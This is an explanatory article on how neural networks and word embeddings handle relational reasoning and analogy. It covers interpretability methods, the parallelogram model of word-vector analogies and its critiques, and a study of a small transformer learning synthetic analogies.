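# Relational reasoning in neural networks: from the geometry of representations to the computation behind an analogy

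## What do relational reasoning, geometry and computation mean in a neural network?

Relational reasoning means drawing conclusions from the relations between things rather than from the properties of each thing alone. For example, someone who knows that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla can conclude that Anna is taller than Carla without knowing anyone's height. Analogy is a form of relational reasoning that transfers a relation, or a system of relations, from one pair or domain (the source) to another (the target).

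Psychologists have studied analogy for decades as part of human learning and problem solving. Language models now complete analogies too, and much of the evidence about how they do so is geometric. A neural network represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the vectors of related words often fall into regular patterns. These patterns are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether the network uses them to produce its answers.

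### Relations and analogies

Most research on analogy still starts from the theory that Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). The theory depends on distinguishing kinds of predicate. An attribute takes one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation takes two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Some relations take propositions as arguments. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] joins two relations and so belongs to a higher order than either.

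To interpret "the atom is like the solar system", a listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, then transfers predicates from the solar system (the source) to the atom (the target). The listener discards attributes, such as the sun being yellow, but tends to keep relations, such as the planet revolving around the sun. People favour relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. Systematicity explains why the listener carries over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet but not that it is hotter. Both relations hold between the same two objects, but only the difference in mass is connected to attraction, distance and revolution.

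A four-term analogy such as France : Paris :: Japan : ? is much simpler. It gives one relation between two items, and the solver has to complete a second pair. Similarity between the terms matters as little here as it does with the atom. Gentner points out that 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better an analogy than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. But the layout of a four-term problem shows which items correspond, while with the atom and the solar system, the solver has to find the correspondences and choose among many relations. A network that answers "Tokyo" has therefore done only part of what structure-mapping describes. The task in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lies somewhere between the two. A small network has to find an entity's counterpart in another domain, using only the entity's relational role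 to identify it.

In 1983, Gentner doubted that spatial models could support the theory. On that view, multidimensional spaces represent the attributes of objects well, but relations between objects poorly and higher-order relations worst. Spatial models looked more promising for four-term problems. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) recalls a 1973 model by Rumelhart and Abrahamson that treated these problems as moves through a mental space. Given "horse is to donkey as wolf is to", people chose "fox", whose position relative to "wolf" matches that of "donkey" relative to "horse". Researchers later found the same parallelogram shape in word vectors.

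A model's answers alone do not show which process produced them. The entry also describes a dispute over GPT-3's good results on a battery of analogy problems in 2023, and over a 2024 study in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems outside their training data. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a model can still reach a correct answer either by carrying over a relation or by recalling something from training, and telling these apart requires looking inside the model.

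### One prompt through a transformer

Take the prompt "France is to Paris as Japan is to", in the format that Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used to study language models. A transformer, the architecture behind most such models, first splits the text into tokens. Suppose that each word here is one token, which makes eight. (Longer words often need more.)

The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector that may have thousands of entries. At this stage the vector for "Japan" contains no information from the token "France", so it is the same as it would be in a recipe or a football report, apart from any information about its position.

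A stack of layers now revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

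The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position is that position's hidden state after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Information that one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it.

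Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from every position it may draw on, and turns the resulting scores into weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to one. It then adds to position $t$ a weighted mix of transformed vectors from positions $s$:

$$\text{out}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V h_s.$$

The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. The restriction $s \le t$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Paris" can contain information about "France", but not the reverse. The model can therefore compute how the two are related only at "Paris" or later, and the result must reach the final "to" to affect the answer.

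The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, so an MLP may well supply the fact that Tokyo is Japan's capital. After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the vector at the final "to" by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Tokyo" has the highest probability.

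The model could have reached "Tokyo" in several ways that the architecture allows. One head might bring "capital of" from the position of "Paris" while another brings "Japan", and a feed-forward block might then supply the city. The model might instead add something like the offset between France and Paris, which is the difference between their vectors, to the vector for "Japan". Or it might rely on a strong association between "Japan" and "Tokyo" and not use the first pair. These are different computations, meaning different sequences of operations by which the weights turn a prompt into scores. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour, though philosophers of science define the word more strictly.

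Representational geometry consists of the distances, directions and shapes formed by the vectors a network computes between input and output. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. The rotation would change the coordinates but preserve distances and angles. So the coordinates mean nothing on their own, and a direction affects the output only through the matrices that act on it.

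### Tools that observe

Observational tools examine a model's hidden states without changing its computation. The most familiar is the principal component plot, which draws a set of hidden states on two axes. The first axis is the direction along which the states vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. If countries lie on one side and capitals on the other, the model's states for the two groups do differ. But the plot omits all other dimensions, and the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that affect the model's answer.

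Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two offsets, such as Paris minus France and Tokyo minus Japan, measures their parallelism. A high value shows that the offsets have nearly the same direction, but not that the model uses either offset in its computation. Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between items connected in a chosen graph, is also an observational measure.

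Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests a hypothesis about how a whole set of vectors is arranged. The researcher computes a table of the similarities between every pair of vectors and correlates it with the table the hypothesis predicts, which might have high values for words that share a relation and low values for the rest. A good match supports the hypothesis as a description of the arrangement, but rival hypotheses may match just as well, so comparing them is more informative than testing one alone.

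A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property out of hidden states. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from a hidden state $h$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and the function $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples means that the property is decodable, but this needs a check because a flexible enough probe can learn almost any labelling. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task from Hewitt and Liang, in which the same kind of probe learns random labels. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, shows how much of the success comes from the representation. Low accuracy proves little, because the probe may be too weak.

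The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the state at an intermediate layer, showing which token the model would predict if that layer were the last. If "Tokyo" ranks first halfway through the layers, the state there already points towards that token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

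Patchscopes has features of both families of tools. It inserts a hidden state from the original run into a second run, whose prompt is designed to make the model describe that state. This is an intervention in the second run. The description is evidence about what the state contains, but it does not show that the original run used that content.

### Tools that intervene

The plainest intervention is ablation: remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative such as an average, and see what happens to the answer. Ablation can also target a single direction. In amnesic probing, a researcher trains a probe, takes its direction $w$, and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

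$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

If performance drops, what the researcher removed contributed to it. That may be more than the intended property, since erasure is seldom clean.

Attention knockout blocks attention between positions without directly editing their states. Lee and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to one earlier position at a time, over a window covering a fifth of the layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, blocking the first term ("France" in the running example) had little effect, while blocking the second or third noticeably impaired performance. The model may still use the first term, because the state at "Paris" may already contain information about "France" from earlier layers, and the final position can still attend to "Paris" when "France" is blocked.

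Activation patching runs a model on a source prompt and a slightly different target prompt, then reruns the target with one internal state replaced by a state from the source run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source is about the Eiffel Tower and the target is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the target run, the answer changed to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that state and "Paris" only third, so its top-ranked token would have been a poor guide to the effect of the patch.

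For analogies, one might patch between "France is to Paris as Japan is to" and "France is to French as Japan is to", which differ only in the second term. Suppose that copying the state at "Paris" into the second prompt changed the answer from "Japanese" to "Tokyo". The patch might have moved the relation "capital of", but it would also have moved the fact that Paris is a city, and that alone might be enough to change the answer. A patch transfers everything that distinguishes the two states, so how much one can conclude depends on the choice of prompts.

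Steering adds a chosen vector, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to a hidden state while the model runs. If the output shifts steadily as $\alpha$ grows, the researcher has found a way to control the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that the vector may mix several concepts and may affect the output through mechanisms the model does not normally use.

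Joshi and colleagues sort all these methods by the kind of claim each supports. Probes, principal components and the logit lens establish associations. Ablation, patching and steering establish the average effect of an edit on the prompts tested. A successful patch shows that the state was sufficient to shift the output in that setting, but not that the model needs that state or that no other pathway would serve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) says researchers should also state the further conditions their claims depend on. For patching, these are that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the behavioural measure captures the property of interest. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half allowed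 a stronger reading than their evidence supported. They attributed this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field, not to unreliable findings.

### A property that a network encodes and does not use

A very small network is enough to show why the distinction matters. Let its hidden states have two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is $+1$ for a city and $-1$ for a country. The second is $+1$ for Asia and $-1$ for Europe. That gives four points:

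- France $(-1,-1)$
- Paris $(+1,-1)$
- Japan $(-1,+1)$
- Tokyo $(+1,+1)$

The network's only task is to classify whether a word names a city. Its output layer computes $y = 3a + 0b$ and labels the word "city" when $y$ is positive.

Every observational tool detects the continent. The four points form a square. The offsets from France to Japan and from Paris to Tokyo are both $(0, 2)$, so their parallelism is exactly 1. A linear probe reads the continent from $b$ with no errors. RSA cannot separate the two properties either, because the table of distances correlates at 0.5 both with the hypothesis that the items group by continent and with the hypothesis that they group into cities and countries.

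Suppose we intervene on the hidden state by changing Tokyo's $b$ from $+1$ to $-1$. Its vector then matches that of Paris, but $y$ stays at 3. Flipping the sign of $a$ instead lowers $y$ to $-3$. In general, moving a hidden state by $\delta$ changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w = (3, 0)$ holds the output weights. This product is zero for a step of any size along the continent direction. If we replaced the weights with $(0, 3)$, the network would distinguish Asia from Europe and ignore cities. The two networks have identical vectors, so analyzing the vectors alone could not show which task either one performs.

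Trained networks contain similar cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layers, a probe can accurately decode the count from the positions that show objects, yet patching those positions hardly affects the answer. This may be because attention has already moved the count to a separate summary position. In the middle layers, the object positions do influence the answer, although a probe can only weakly decode the count from them. A search that kept only the most decodable states would therefore miss the layers where the object positions matter to the answer.

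*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related split within single activations. The study used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranked the features by their alignment with a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more than removing the same number that ranked high only for probe alignment.

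If intervening along a probe's direction has no effect on a model's output, the model may still use the property being probed, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary least-squares probes tend to choose directions along which the hidden states barely vary but which still carry a faint trace of the property. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, these probes decoded the property well, but intervening along their directions had no effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found directions that did change the output once the researchers tuned the penalty by testing interventions, which showed that the models were using the property.

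Redundancy can also hide a cause. Suppose the small network has a third number $c$ that always equals $a$, and its output is now $y = 3a + 0b + 3c$. For Tokyo, $y$ is now 6. Deleting $a$ lowers $y$ to 3, so the network still answers "city". A researcher who recorded only the answer would conclude that $a$ plays no part, even though it supplied half of $y$.

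## Do parallelograms in word vectors show that a model reasons by analogy?

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram model of analogy in 1973 as an account of human reasoning. They represented the mental space of animal words in a few dimensions using multidimensional scaling, which places words farther apart the more dissimilar they are. In the model, a solver completes an analogy by starting at the third word and repeating the step from the first word to the second. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, note that the model worked well for this small set of words but developed little over the next four decades.

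Interest returned in 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tried the same arithmetic on vectors from a neural network trained to predict words in broadcast news. The network had not been trained on analogies, but arithmetic on its best vectors gave the correct word, out of a vocabulary of 82,000, for 39.6% of questions about adjective, noun and verb forms. Similar results soon followed for word2vec and GloVe, two methods that learn one fixed vector per word from large amounts of text. "King minus man plus woman equals queen" became the standard illustration.

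### The rule, with small numbers

Write the problem as $a : b :: c : \,?$ and use the same letters for the words' vectors. The rule answers with the word $x$ whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $b - a + c$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\, \cos(x,\; b - a + c).$$

Suppose a vocabulary has five words with these made-up vectors:

- France $(3, 0, 0)$
- Paris $(3, 0, 1)$
- Japan $(0, 3, 0)$
- Tokyo $(0, 3, 1)$
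- Rome $(2, 1, 1)$

The offset from France to Paris is $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding it to Japan gives $(0, 3, 1)$, which is Tokyo's vector, so Tokyo's cosine with the result is 1. Japan comes next at 0.95, then Rome at 0.52, Paris at 0.10 and France at 0. France, Paris, Tokyo and Japan form a parallelogram because the sides France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo are equal and parallel.

### Why word counts produce parallelograms

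Word2vec learns from pairs of words that occur close together in text. It keeps two vectors for each word, one for when the word is the target and one for when it is context for another word. For every real pair, training draws $k$ random pairs and adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of the target and context vectors is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 what this procedure converges to if it fits the data perfectly. Let $x$ be a target word's vector and $u_w$ the context vector of the word $w$. Then

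$$x \cdot u_w = \text{PMI}(x, w) - \log k, \qquad \text{PMI}(x,w) = \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w)}.$$

PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often $w$ appears near $x$ than in general. Word2vec is therefore a compressed table of logarithms of co-occurrence rates.

The logarithm is what makes offsets possible. The creators of GloVe had conjectured that an analogy holds when the two pairs have the same ratios of co-occurrence, and Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for word2vec. The proof is short. Subtract the equation for $a$ from the equation for $b$, and both $\log k$ and $p(w)$ cancel:

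$$(b - a)\cdot u_w = \log \frac{p(w \mid b)}{p(w \mid a)}.$$

Now suppose that for every context word $w$ the ratio is the same for the pair $c, d$:

$$\frac{p(w \mid b)}{p(w \mid a)} = \frac{p(w \mid d)}{p(w \mid c)}.$$

Then $\big[(b - a) - (d - c)\big]\cdot u_w = 0$ for every $w$. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $b - a = d - c$. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

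For example, suppose "mayor" is four times as common near "Paris" as near "France", "exports" is half as common, and the same ratios hold for "Tokyo" and "Japan". If the context vectors for "mayor" and "exports" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the offsets from "France" to "Paris" and from "Japan" to "Tokyo" both equal $(\log 4, -\log 2)$, or about $(1.39, -0.69)$. The offsets can match even if "Paris" and "Tokyo" have quite different neighbours in the text, because they depend only on how word frequencies change from country to capital.

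Real embeddings satisfy these equations only approximately, and more closely for common pairs than for rare ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the rule solved 95.4% of questions about the capitals of well-known countries, where the country and its capital appear together a median of about 3,400 times in Wikipedia. It solved 9.2% of questions about countries' currencies, where the median was 19. Someone who knows what a currency is would not expect the currency questions to be so much harder.

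The derivation does not explain why the ratios should match. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, base their answer on paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the words that appear near all members of one set are distributed like those that appear near all members of the other. If "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "woman" and "king" together, the vector for "queen" equals king − man + woman plus error terms. One term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure statistical dependence between the words within each set. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that real analogies meet these conditions.

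A more concrete answer comes from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, a word is a list of attributes with values $+1$ or $-1$, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and each attribute influences the word's neighbours independently of the rest. Independence makes the co-occurrence rate a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum. If $s$ is the target word's value on one attribute and $t$ is the context word's value, that attribute contributes

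$$\delta + \eta(s + t) + \gamma s t.$$

Switching $s$ from $-1$ to $+1$ adds $2\eta + 2\gamma t$. This amount depends on the context word but not on the target word's other attributes, so going from "man" to "woman" changes the log co-occurrences exactly as going from "king" to "queen" does. The four word vectors therefore form a parallelogram, by the derivation above.

The pattern is also robust to missing data and noise. In simulations, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words and added noise, and the rule still solved nearly all the analogies. When they removed the co-occurrences of the tested pairs, such as "king" with "queen", from Wikipedia's counts, accuracy barely fell. The parallelogram therefore does not depend on a memorised link between the two words of a pair. But it still comes from the statistics of the surrounding text, and nothing in the training procedure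 compares one pair with another.

### What the standard test measures

The benchmark that made word2vec analogies famous contains 19,544 questions. The usual procedure removes the three input words from the possible answers, which greatly affects the score, so a high score may not show that the offsets are consistent.

If Tokyo moves from $(0, 3, 1)$ to $(1, 3, 0)$ in the five-word example, the offset from Japan to Tokyo becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. This is perpendicular to the offset from France to Paris, so there is no parallelogram. The rule still computes $(0, 3, 1)$. The nearest word is Japan, with a cosine of 0.95, followed by Tokyo at 0.90. The procedure then removes Japan, which leaves Tokyo as the answer, and the test counts it as correct.

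Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that when the input words were allowed as answers, the nearest word to $b - a + c$ was $c$ itself in 93% of cases and $b$ in another 5%, which leaves at most about 2% for the right answer. Excluding the input words is a sensible way to get better answers, since a person would not give one of them either, but it makes the test a poor measure of geometry. When the offset $b - a$ is small, the search stays near $c$, so a space can score well just because the right answer is a close neighbour of $c$.

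Linzen tested how much of the score comes from such neighbours by trying rules that do not use the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of $c$ solved 70% of the questions about plurals, and even moving in the opposite direction, to $a - b + c$, solved 45%. Plurals were the extreme case. Over the whole benchmark, the full rule scored 60%, compared with roughly 24% for the nearest neighbour of $c$ and 31% for a rule that used only $b$ and $c$. The offset therefore contributes to the score but accounts for only part of it.

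Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "Athens is to Greece" became "Greece is to Athens". This changes only the sign of the offset, so accuracy should not change if consistent offsets explained the scores. Accuracy fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. The second drop is less surprising because a state has many cities.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the exercise on a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Again the nearest word was usually $c$ when the input words were allowed as answers, and accuracy was lower when the right answer was farther from the inputs. They also showed how irregular offsets can be for a simple relation. They took ten pairs that add "re-" to a verb and added each pair's offset to "marry". Only "apply : reapply"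 led to "remarry", while "tell : retell" led to "betrothed" and "discover : rediscover" to "marrying".

Word vectors can encode a relation even when the rule fails. Rogers and colleagues point to earlier work in which a classifier trained on many example pairs recovered relations that the offset had missed, so the vectors contained that information in a form other than a constant offset.

Measuring parallelism directly avoids the trouble with neighbours, but offsets can be parallel even when the pairs are mismatched. If all capitals lie in roughly the same direction from all countries, the offset from France to London will be nearly parallel to the one from China to Ottawa. High parallelism would then show that the vectors separate countries from capitals, not that they match each country with its own capital. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) therefore measured the two properties separately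 in *Analogies minus analogy test*. They concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode real regularities.

### Human judgments and the parallelogram

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of how people reason by analogy, so it matters whether it fits people's judgments. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs are, on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of the pairs' offsets. The fit varied widely and was best for relations between an agent and an instrument, such as farmer : tractor. For words with similar meanings and for contrasts such as old : young, cosine similarity did not predict the ratings at all.

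Better vectors might fix that, but two further findings by Chen and colleagues apply to any model that represents a pair by one offset and compares offsets by cosine or distance. Cosine is symmetric, since $\cos(u, v) = \cos(v, u)$, so the order in which people see two pairs should not matter. Yet 77 of 500 comparisons produced significantly different ratings in the two orders, when about 25 would be expected by chance. The average rating was 4.76 when people saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 when they saw "exhausted : run" first. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who start with "angry : smile" think "an angry person doesn't want to smile", which carries over to running when exhausted. People who start with "exhausted : run" may have the more obvious thought that running causes exhaustion, which does not carry over to smiling and anger.

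The other finding is that people can judge two word pairs to be similar to a third but not to each other. Offsets are more constrained, because two offsets that each lie within 30 degrees of a third must lie within 60 degrees of each other, so their cosine is at least 0.5. People judge "nurse : patient" to be similar to "mother : baby", because both involve care, and "mother : baby" to be similar to "frog : tadpole", because both involve a parent and its young, but they do not judge "nurse : patient" to be similar to "frog : tadpole". Across twelve such triads, the two good comparisons had mean ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, and the bad one had 2.99. Word2vec and GloVe showed no significant difference between the good and bad comparisons. People seem to select a relation that suits the comparison, whereas a single offset combines everything that distinguishes the two words.

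The parallelogram may describe which analogies people find good without describing how they produce them. Peterson and colleagues (2020) found that similarity to $c$ predicted the full range of people's completions better than the parallelogram did. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate the answers. On average, people rated answers from five of the models above answers from other people. The advantage was larger where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram more closely in GloVe's vectors, and it disappeared when the comparison covered only each group's most common answers.

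Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern inside four of the models. The fit in GloVe's vectors predicted human ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. For vectors from the models' own layers, the coefficients ranged from 0.033 to 0.094 when each word appeared alone, and were lower still when the words appeared within the analogy. So a model can give answers that complete parallelograms in another system's vectors while its own vectors show the pattern only weakly, which means that such answers alone don't show that the model uses parallelograms to produce them. However, the study measured correlations with ratings and did not intervene on the models, and they may use offsets in some form that the measurement missed.

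### Relations that no single offset can represent

Some relations would defeat the rule even with perfect data. Suppose adding one vector $f$ carries every word to its partner, and the relation is symmetric, as "is married to" or "is the opposite of" are. Then

$$a + f = b \quad \text{and} \quad b + f = a.$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $a + 2f = a$, so $f = 0$ and $a = b$. The offset can represent the relation only if both partners have the same vector, in which case their vectors can't be used to tell them apart.

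This may partly explain why cosine similarity did so badly on contrasts in Chen and colleagues' data, since pairs of opposites have no natural order. The problem goes away if the pairs are always listed in the same direction. The standard benchmark includes opposites such as acceptable : unacceptable, where the negative form always comes second, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report 55.4% accuracy on them. An offset can represent "make negative", but not an operation that also turns the negative form back into the original.

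The same algebra rules out exact offsets for other common relations. If Chicago $+ f$ and Springfield $+ f$ both equal Illinois, Chicago and Springfield must have the same vector. If adding $f$ to each day of the week gives the next day, adding it seven times gives the original day, so $7f = 0$ and $f$ is again zero. Searching for the nearest word hides some of these failures, because the computed vector only has to be close to the right word's vector.

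The limit applies only to translation, meaning the addition of a constant vector, and not to other geometric operations. Suppose "hot" is at $(2, 1)$ and "cold" is at $(2, -1)$. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns either word's vector into the other's, and a single matrix can do this for every pair of opposites arranged this way. Similarly, a rotation by one seventh of a turn can take each day of the week to the next. A researcher who finds no constant offset may therefore have looked for the wrong operation.

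### A network built to add offsets

In *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, Dats (2026) explored what translation can do by building a network that has to use it to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input.

The network has three parts. An encoder $E$ turns each grid into vectors without access to the other grids. A "reasoner" with no learned parameters subtracts each example's input from its output, averages the difference over the grid, and then averages over the $n$ examples:

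$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mean}\big(E(b_i) - E(a_i)\big).$$

Finally, a decoder takes $E(c) + \hat{x}$, the new input's encoding plus the average offset, and produces the output grid. The decoder is not given the examples, so $\hat{x}$ is its only source of information about the puzzle's rule.

Dats trained this network from scratch and tested it on 400 puzzles. It solved 6%, while a standard transformer that used about four times as much computation solved 3%. When both networks also trained briefly on each test puzzle's examples, the scores rose to 26% and 19%. Offsets from the same puzzle had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.01 for offsets from different puzzles, although the training objective scored only the output grids.

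Here the parallelism is informative about computation, because the network's design guarantees that it adds the offset and that the decoder depends on the result. Dats concludes that analogical reasoning does not require symbolic machinery or large-scale attention. The scores support only the narrower claim that one averaged offset is enough for some puzzles when combined with a learned encoder and decoder, which may contribute more to the solution than the offset does. The encoder can arrange grids so that a complicated change becomes a simple step, and the decoder can treat $\hat{x}$ as a label for the rule instead of a literal displacement.

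Symmetry can still give two different rules the same vector. Suppose a puzzle's rule is "reflect the grid" and its two examples show the same pair of grids in opposite directions. If the encoder treats inputs and outputs alike, the two differences cancel and $\hat{x} = 0$. A puzzle whose rule is "copy the grid" also gives $\hat{x} = 0$, so the decoder cannot distinguish the two rules.

Word2vec contains no counterpart to this reasoner. The network's only operation on a pair of words is the dot product of a target vector and a context vector, which indicates how strongly the two words go together. After training, the researcher's own program does the subtraction and addition, searches the vocabulary and removes the input words. The parallelogram shows that such a program can exploit the vectors, but not that any model performs the addition.

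The same gap exists for parallelograms in a transformer's hidden states, but a transformer adds vectors to its residual stream at every layer, so it could carry out the step itself. Researchers have looked for such additions inside language models. Minegishi and colleagues studied a simpler case, a small transformer with a special functor token that prompts it for an entity's counterpart in another category.

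## How does a small transformer learn to solve analogies?

Minegishi and colleagues wanted to separate transferring a relation from remembering an association, so they trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts and knew exactly what its training data contained. The facts describe two categories, or sets of entities, that share no members but have the same pattern of relations. After training, the model has to name an entity's counterpart in the other category when the training data didn't include that pair.

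The model learned to solve analogies under some training conditions, and its vectors changed in a regular way as it learned. Minegishi and colleagues interpret these changes as a two-part mechanism in which the embeddings of the two categories line up, and the model then adds one vector to get from an entity to its counterpart.

### Two categories with matching relations

Suppose the first category contains the entities A, B and C, and the second contains their counterparts A′, B′ and C′. Every ordered pair in the first category has a random relation label, such as r17 for the step from A to B and r40 for the step from B to C, but pairs that start from the same entity must have different labels. Corresponding pairs in the second category have the same labels, so r17 also leads from A′ to B′. The entities and labels are all arbitrary tokens, and the token A′ does not resemble the token A.

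There are three kinds of fact:

- An atomic fact gives one step, as in (A, r17, B) or (A′, r17, B′).
- A compositional fact gives two steps and omits the entity in the middle, as in (A, r17, r40, C).
- An analogical fact uses the functor token f to link an entity to its counterpart, as in (A, f, A′).

The model must predict the last token of each fact from the tokens before it. By default, a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical facts are held out for testing. If (C, f, C′) is held out, the relations still contain enough information to find C′, because the label r40 leads from B to C and from B′ to C′, and every other label attached to C has a match at C′ in the same way.

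The default task has 20 entities and 10,000 relation labels. The default model is a very small transformer, with one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers.

### The order of learning

In a run with ten entities, the model first fitted the training facts, then began to answer the held-out compositional questions, and only later answered the analogical ones. Minegishi and colleagues then varied the data, the training settings and the size of the model. Composition was fairly robust to these changes, but the model often learned analogy much later or not at all.

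Adding entities delayed analogy much more than composition. With only 100 relation labels, analogy never emerged. It also didn't emerge when 90% of the analogical facts were held out of training. The proportion of compositional facts in training had little effect on analogy.

The training settings mattered too. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the model learn analogy earlier at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1 but prevented it from learning analogy at a strength of 1. The model still learned composition at even the strongest setting. A learning rate that was too high harmed both abilities.

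For the May 2026 version of the paper, Minegishi and colleagues tried several learning rates and found that deeper models could reach high accuracy on analogy with a suitable one. An earlier version had reported "inverse scaling", because models with more layers did consistently worse, but those runs all used the same learning rate. Width also affected the results. Models with 64-number vectors almost never learned analogy, those with 128 or 256 learned it more often, and those with 512 had more difficulty. These runs also used a fixed learning rate, so this pattern too may reflect how the models were trained and not a limit on what they can learn.

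Two further experiments damaged the relational structure. In one, Minegishi and colleagues replaced a fraction of the second category's labels with random ones, so that the categories no longer matched exactly. Accuracy on analogies fell steadily as the fraction grew. In the other, they removed atomic facts from training. The model got worse at analogies and eventually failed at them, but continued to do well on composition. These results are good evidence that the model's success at analogies depends on the match between the two sets of relations, since a model using some other cue should not have been affected in this way. They don't show what happens inside the model, because the experiments manipulated the training data.

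The functor token makes the task easier than most real analogies, which have no symbol to indicate that a counterpart is needed. Minegishi and colleagues also tried a version without the token, in which the model was given three entities from one category and two from the other and had to supply the third. The model still learned the task, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower level.

### What the task requires

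Ten entities have 90 ordered pairs, so each category contains 90 labelled steps. With 10,000 labels to draw from, about 99% of the steps have a label that appears nowhere else in their category. A label such as r40 therefore usually identifies a single step, unlike "is the mother of", which holds between many pairs of people. The same label appears on the corresponding step in the second category, so it links the two steps. With 1,000 labels, about 92% of steps would have a unique label, and with 100 labels only about 43% would. Analogy may have failed with 100 labels because most steps' labels no longer picked out a single pair of corresponding steps.

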